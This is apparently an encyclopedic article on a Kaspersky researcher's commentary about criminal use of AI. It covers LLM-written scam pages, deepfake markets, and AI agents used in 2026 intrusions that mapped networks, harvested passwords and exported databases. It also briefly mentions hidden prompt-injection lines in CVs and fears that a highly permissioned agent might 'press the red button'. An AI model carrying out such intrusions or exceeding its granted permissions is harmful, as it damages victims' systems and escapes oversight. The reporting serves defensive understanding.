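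The 2024 study's other main recommendation, to limit what an LLM-based system can do, has held up better because it doesn't rely on detecting the attack. If the model can summarise CVs but not reject anyone, and the recruiter also reads the originals, a hidden line can do little damage. For agents, Kaspersky's 2025 blog post recommends minimal access by default and human approval before an agent exports data or uses an outside tool. Judging by their titles, none of the ten defence exercises in Tushkanov's course covers restricting an agent's permissions, although the lectures may.

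## Criminal use of AI: the scam-page study and press commentary

Fraudsters also use LLMs to write fake websites. Securelist's *Loose-lipped neural networks and lazy scammers* collects pages whose makers forgot to check the model's text. The article mentions a model with a March 2024 knowledge cutoff, so it was published after that, probably in the same year. IT-Online quoted Tushkanov on the subject, but it is unconfirmed whether he wrote the Securelist article.

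### Why varied pages are hard to block

Most of the pages imitate cryptocurrency exchanges or wallets. A wallet is a program that holds the secret keys to its owner's cryptocurrency, and anyone who obtains those keys can steal the funds.

Fraudsters had already automated much of the work, such as registering domain names, obtaining security certificates and publishing pages on free hosting services. The text was harder to automate. Fraudsters could pay people to write it or use a "synonymizer", a program that swaps words for synonyms and produces clumsy prose. An LLM writes a fairly good new text for every page at almost no cost.

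Suppose a fraudster puts the same login guide on 200 web addresses. An analyst who finds one copy can pick out an unusual sentence, and a filter that searches for that sentence will block the other 199. If an LLM has written a separate guide for each address, that filter blocks only one page. Filtering then has to rely on what the pages still share, such as their structure or metadata (descriptions in a page's code that visitors don't see), or on machine learning that recognises similar texts as well as identical ones.

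Netcraft's *Scam Sites at Scale*, published by a company that finds and takes down fraudulent sites, describes the same trick in emails. Some phishing emails about lost family photos contained the line "Certainly! Here are 50 more phrases for a family photo". The sender had probably asked an LLM for interchangeable phrases, so that a program could pick one at random for each email, and pasted in the model's introduction too. Netcraft also found one fake investment firm's text on another's site, with many words replaced by synonyms. The second fraudster had apparently stolen the text and had an LLM rewrite it.

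### A fake MetaMask page

One page in the Securelist collection targeted users of the MetaMask wallet. It included the sentence "I apologize for the previous response not meeting your word count requirement."

The apology shows that the model had answered at least once before. A person may have found the first article too short and asked for a longer one in the same chat, or a program may have counted the words and sent the article back automatically. Securelist describes the program as more likely because the apology was inside one of the page's code tags, and a person formatting the text by hand would probably have removed it.

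If that is right, the fraudster had an automated process that checked the length of each text but not its content. The apology doesn't show who ran the process, which model it used or how many other pages it produced.

### Refusals, dates and favourite words

Other pages contained outright refusals. A fake page for the exchange KuCoin included the model's message that it couldn't provide login links. The metadata of a page imitating the exchange STON.fi contained the model's request for keywords instead of the search-engine description the fraudster had wanted. A page imitating the cryptocurrency network Polygon broke off with a note about the model's character limit. Its code linked to an online service that builds whole websites from a written description.

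A second kind of trace is the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has no information. Fake pages included cutoffs of September 2021, January 2022 and January 2023, and the last two belonged to the same campaign. Securelist suggests using these dates to estimate when fraudsters wrote the pages and how long a campaign lasted. But a cutoff only gives the earliest date a page could have been written. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 with a September 2021 cutoff, so a page with that cutoff could easily have been written a year or two later.

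Typical AI vocabulary is weaker evidence that a model wrote a page. OpenAI's models were known for overusing "delve" and phrases such as "ever-evolving world", but people write these too, and Securelist treats them only as hints. They are more convincing alongside other signs. Several pages with "delve", for example, also disguised words in their titles with odd characters, much like the "0fflce" in the fake Microsoft link.

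### How common are such pages?

The Securelist article shows about twenty pages and doesn't estimate how many exist. In 2024, Netcraft was finding thousands of fraudulent websites with AI-written text each week, and the number rose 3.95-fold between March and August.

Netcraft reported a rise from 165 to 450 domains a day in July alone. It dates the lower figure to the week around 1 January, but probably means 1 July, since it presents the increase as July's. It links the jump to one criminal or group that used LLMs to rewrite product descriptions for fake shops, but attributes only 30% of the increase to that actor.

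Netcraft counted only clear-cut cases, so the real number of AI-written scam sites was higher. It gives no total for fraudulent sites, so the AI-written share is unknown.

Such counts will also become harder to interpret. According to Securelist, these telltale phrases are an unreliable basis for detection because a program can replace them automatically and future models may use different ones. A lower count in a later study could mean that fraudsters had stopped using LLMs, or only that they had started deleting the phrases.

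### Deepfakes, 2023 to 2025

Tushkanov's earliest known comments on criminals' use of AI were about deepfakes, which are forged images, audio or video made with AI. Kaspersky credits him with one article on its blog, about the deepfake trade on the darknet, which is almost certainly *How real is deepfake threat?* (9 May 2023). The researchers searched underground forums for deepfake services, selected examples by hand and found far more buyers than sellers.

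In a press release about the research, Kaspersky quoted Tushkanov as saying that criminals were increasingly using deepfakes for cryptocurrency fraud and to get past biometric checks, such as those that compare a customer's face with a photo. He took the high demand as a sign that they would pay significant sums. That inference is reasonable, but demand is weak evidence of increasing use, because many would-be buyers presumably go without when sellers are scarce.

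Another 2023 Kaspersky release reported prices of up to $20,000 per minute. In it, Tushkanov gave examples of completed frauds, which IT-Online also printed. The chief executive of a British energy firm had sent $243,000 to a fraudster who imitated the voice of the parent company's head, and a similar fraud in the United Arab Emirates had cost $400,000.

In 2024, Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site, quoted Tushkanov as saying that the technology for high-quality deepfakes was not yet widely available. He expected real-time voice imitation to be among its most likely uses. On 23 September 2025, Kaspersky (2025) reported darknet advertisements for such deepfakes, with fake voice messages from $30 and real-time video from $50. He was therefore right about the use, but his remark about availability was out of date within two years if the sellers could deliver what they advertised.

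According to the same release, deepfakes had become 400 times cheaper. That figure matches the ratio of the highest old price, $20,000 per minute, to the new starting price of $50. The cheapest old offers cost $300 per minute, only six times the new starting price.

### An interview in Malaysia

Arabian Business' *Rise of AI deepfakes* is based on an interview Tushkanov gave at a Kaspersky event in Malaysia in 2024. He said that one photo was enough to make a deepfake, but that a good one took professional artists and an impersonator. He said a low-level criminal's work would have visible flaws, for example around the hair. He also described a simpler fraud, in which someone breaks into a messaging account, finds the owner's voice recordings and uses them to fake voice messages asking the owner's friends for money.

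Tushkanov warned about malware that was disguised as ChatGPT programs and promised users free credits. Kaspersky (2026) later counted more than 92,000 attacks with malware posing as AI services in the first five months of 2026. By then, the disguises also included fake AI agents and a fake version of the chatbot Claude.

He advised employers to train their staff and filter confidential data, but not to ban LLMs at work. He argued that employees who find the tools useful would use them on their own phones anyway.

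### "Uplift" and the human analyst

By 2025, Tushkanov was discussing whole attacks as well as deepfakes. His talk that year, *AI-Related Threat Landscape*, covered the risks of AI agents and attacks on the third-party software that machine learning engineers depend on. His fullest comments are in Kaspersky's *The future of AI in cybersecurity*, a 2025 marketing article that alternates his quotations with the company's own text.

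Tushkanov said that AI lets skilled attackers work faster and gives unskilled ones abilities they didn't have. He called the second effect "uplift". His example was a "script kiddie", an amateur who relies on other people's hacking tools and can now ask ChatGPT instead of studying programming for a month. This is his closest known comment on AI-written malware. But he saw no reason to despair, since AI had given defenders "the same efficiency boost".

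In the surrounding text, Kaspersky goes further than Tushkanov, describing AI-assisted attacks as so alike that they are "not particularly hard to spot". This seems to conflict with the scam-page study, where the difficulty was that no two pages had the same wording. Both can be true if attackers use the same methods with different wording.

Tushkanov said that, in theory, an LLM should be able to make decisions as reliably as a first-line analyst who reads security alerts, if it had the same context. But he said that many investigations could go in several directions, and only a person could tell which one to follow. LLM agents might be able to do this in the future, he said.

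Only the last paragraph of the AI predictions Kaspersky published on 7 January 2026 is clearly Tushkanov's. He expected agents to scan a company's systems continuously, find vulnerabilities and gather context for alerts, so that analysts could focus on decisions. He also expected security tools to accept questions in ordinary language. The prediction is hard to test because he didn't say how many companies would work this way or how well the agents would perform.

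The rest of the release has no named author. It predicted that attackers would use AI at most stages of an attack and would try to hide that they had used it.

### The attacks of 2026

*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) summarises an analysis Kaspersky published in November of an attack on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, a free tool meant for testing an organisation's security. An LLM on the attackers' server planned each step and sent commands to a small program on the victim's computer. The program contained no AI and only carried out the commands.

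The attackers worked by hand at first. They got in through a compromised database server, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they installed the agent, it secured its access and examined the machine in two minutes, then mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later, it moved to other computers, collected passwords and exported a database in less than an hour. Within three to four days of installing the agent, the attackers controlled administrator accounts for the whole network.

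Zorz also covers a larger campaign reported by the security company CrowdStrike. An espionage group linked to China used ARTEX, a system of AI agents, against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine of them. The techniques were familiar, and a human operator chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions.

Other cases show a similar division of labour. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack run partly by a person and partly by an AI agent. Fetterman's *The Closed Quorum* (2026) reports more independent malware that could carry out parts of an attack without an operator.

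These attacks support Tushkanov's point about skilled attackers more than his point about amateurs. The intruders Kaspersky described could already break into a server, and those CrowdStrike described were an established espionage group that used AI to reach more targets. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) similarly summarised that summer's research as showing that AI was adding speed and scale to existing methods.

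AI may take longer to make amateur hackers more capable. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, reported in October that CrowdStrike expected low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months. They can get the tools, since anyone can download CyberStrikeAI.

The claim that defenders get the same boost looks weaker. Intruders planted malicious files on three servers within 13 minutes in an attack on an internet provider that Microsoft investigated, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). If a human analyst takes an hour to read an alert, such an attack may already be over. Attackers can also fail more often than defenders can. The group CrowdStrike described gained a great deal from nine confirmed break-ins among 200 targets, a success rate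 that would put a defender in serious trouble.

Tushkanov's view that only a person could choose the direction of an investigation also soon looked outdated. In the ARTEX campaign, a main agent passed work to planning and worker agents, which kept a shared record of what they had learned. When one route into a network failed, Zorz reports, the agents moved on to another. The planning agents took in roughly 1.4 billion tokens during a single break-in. Deciding where to look next is close to what Tushkanov thought required a person.

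The agents didn't make every such choice alone, since the operator sent them instructions as they worked. Investigating an attack also differs from carrying one out, because an analyst who wrongly dismisses an alert may not get a second chance. Still, Tushkanov had allowed that agents might one day make such choices, and by October 2026 they were making some of them, at least in attacks.

### The 2027 forecast and wider risks

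CNews reported in *Горизонт планирования сокращается* ("The planning horizon is shrinking", 2026) that Kaspersky released its AI forecast for 2027 on 30 November 2026. Whether Tushkanov contributed to the forecast is unconfirmed.

Eugene Kaspersky, the company's founder, had expected a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks to take five years, but it took less than two, according to IT之家's *卡巴斯基CEO警告：AI短期内未必毁灭人类，但正成为黑客新武器* (2026), a Chinese news report from November. He had once thought language models harmless as long as they couldn't reach the "red button", but now thought that an agent with enough permissions might press it. In June, however, he had said that AI would not take the initiative away from people, according to RT's *Касперский* (2026).

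These are not Tushkanov's views, and he has no known public position on whether advanced AI could escape human control or threaten humanity. He came closest in the 2024 interview with Arabian Business, where he said governments that use AI to make decisions about people should tell the public when a decision is automated, let individuals contest it and make a person accountable for the system's mistakes.
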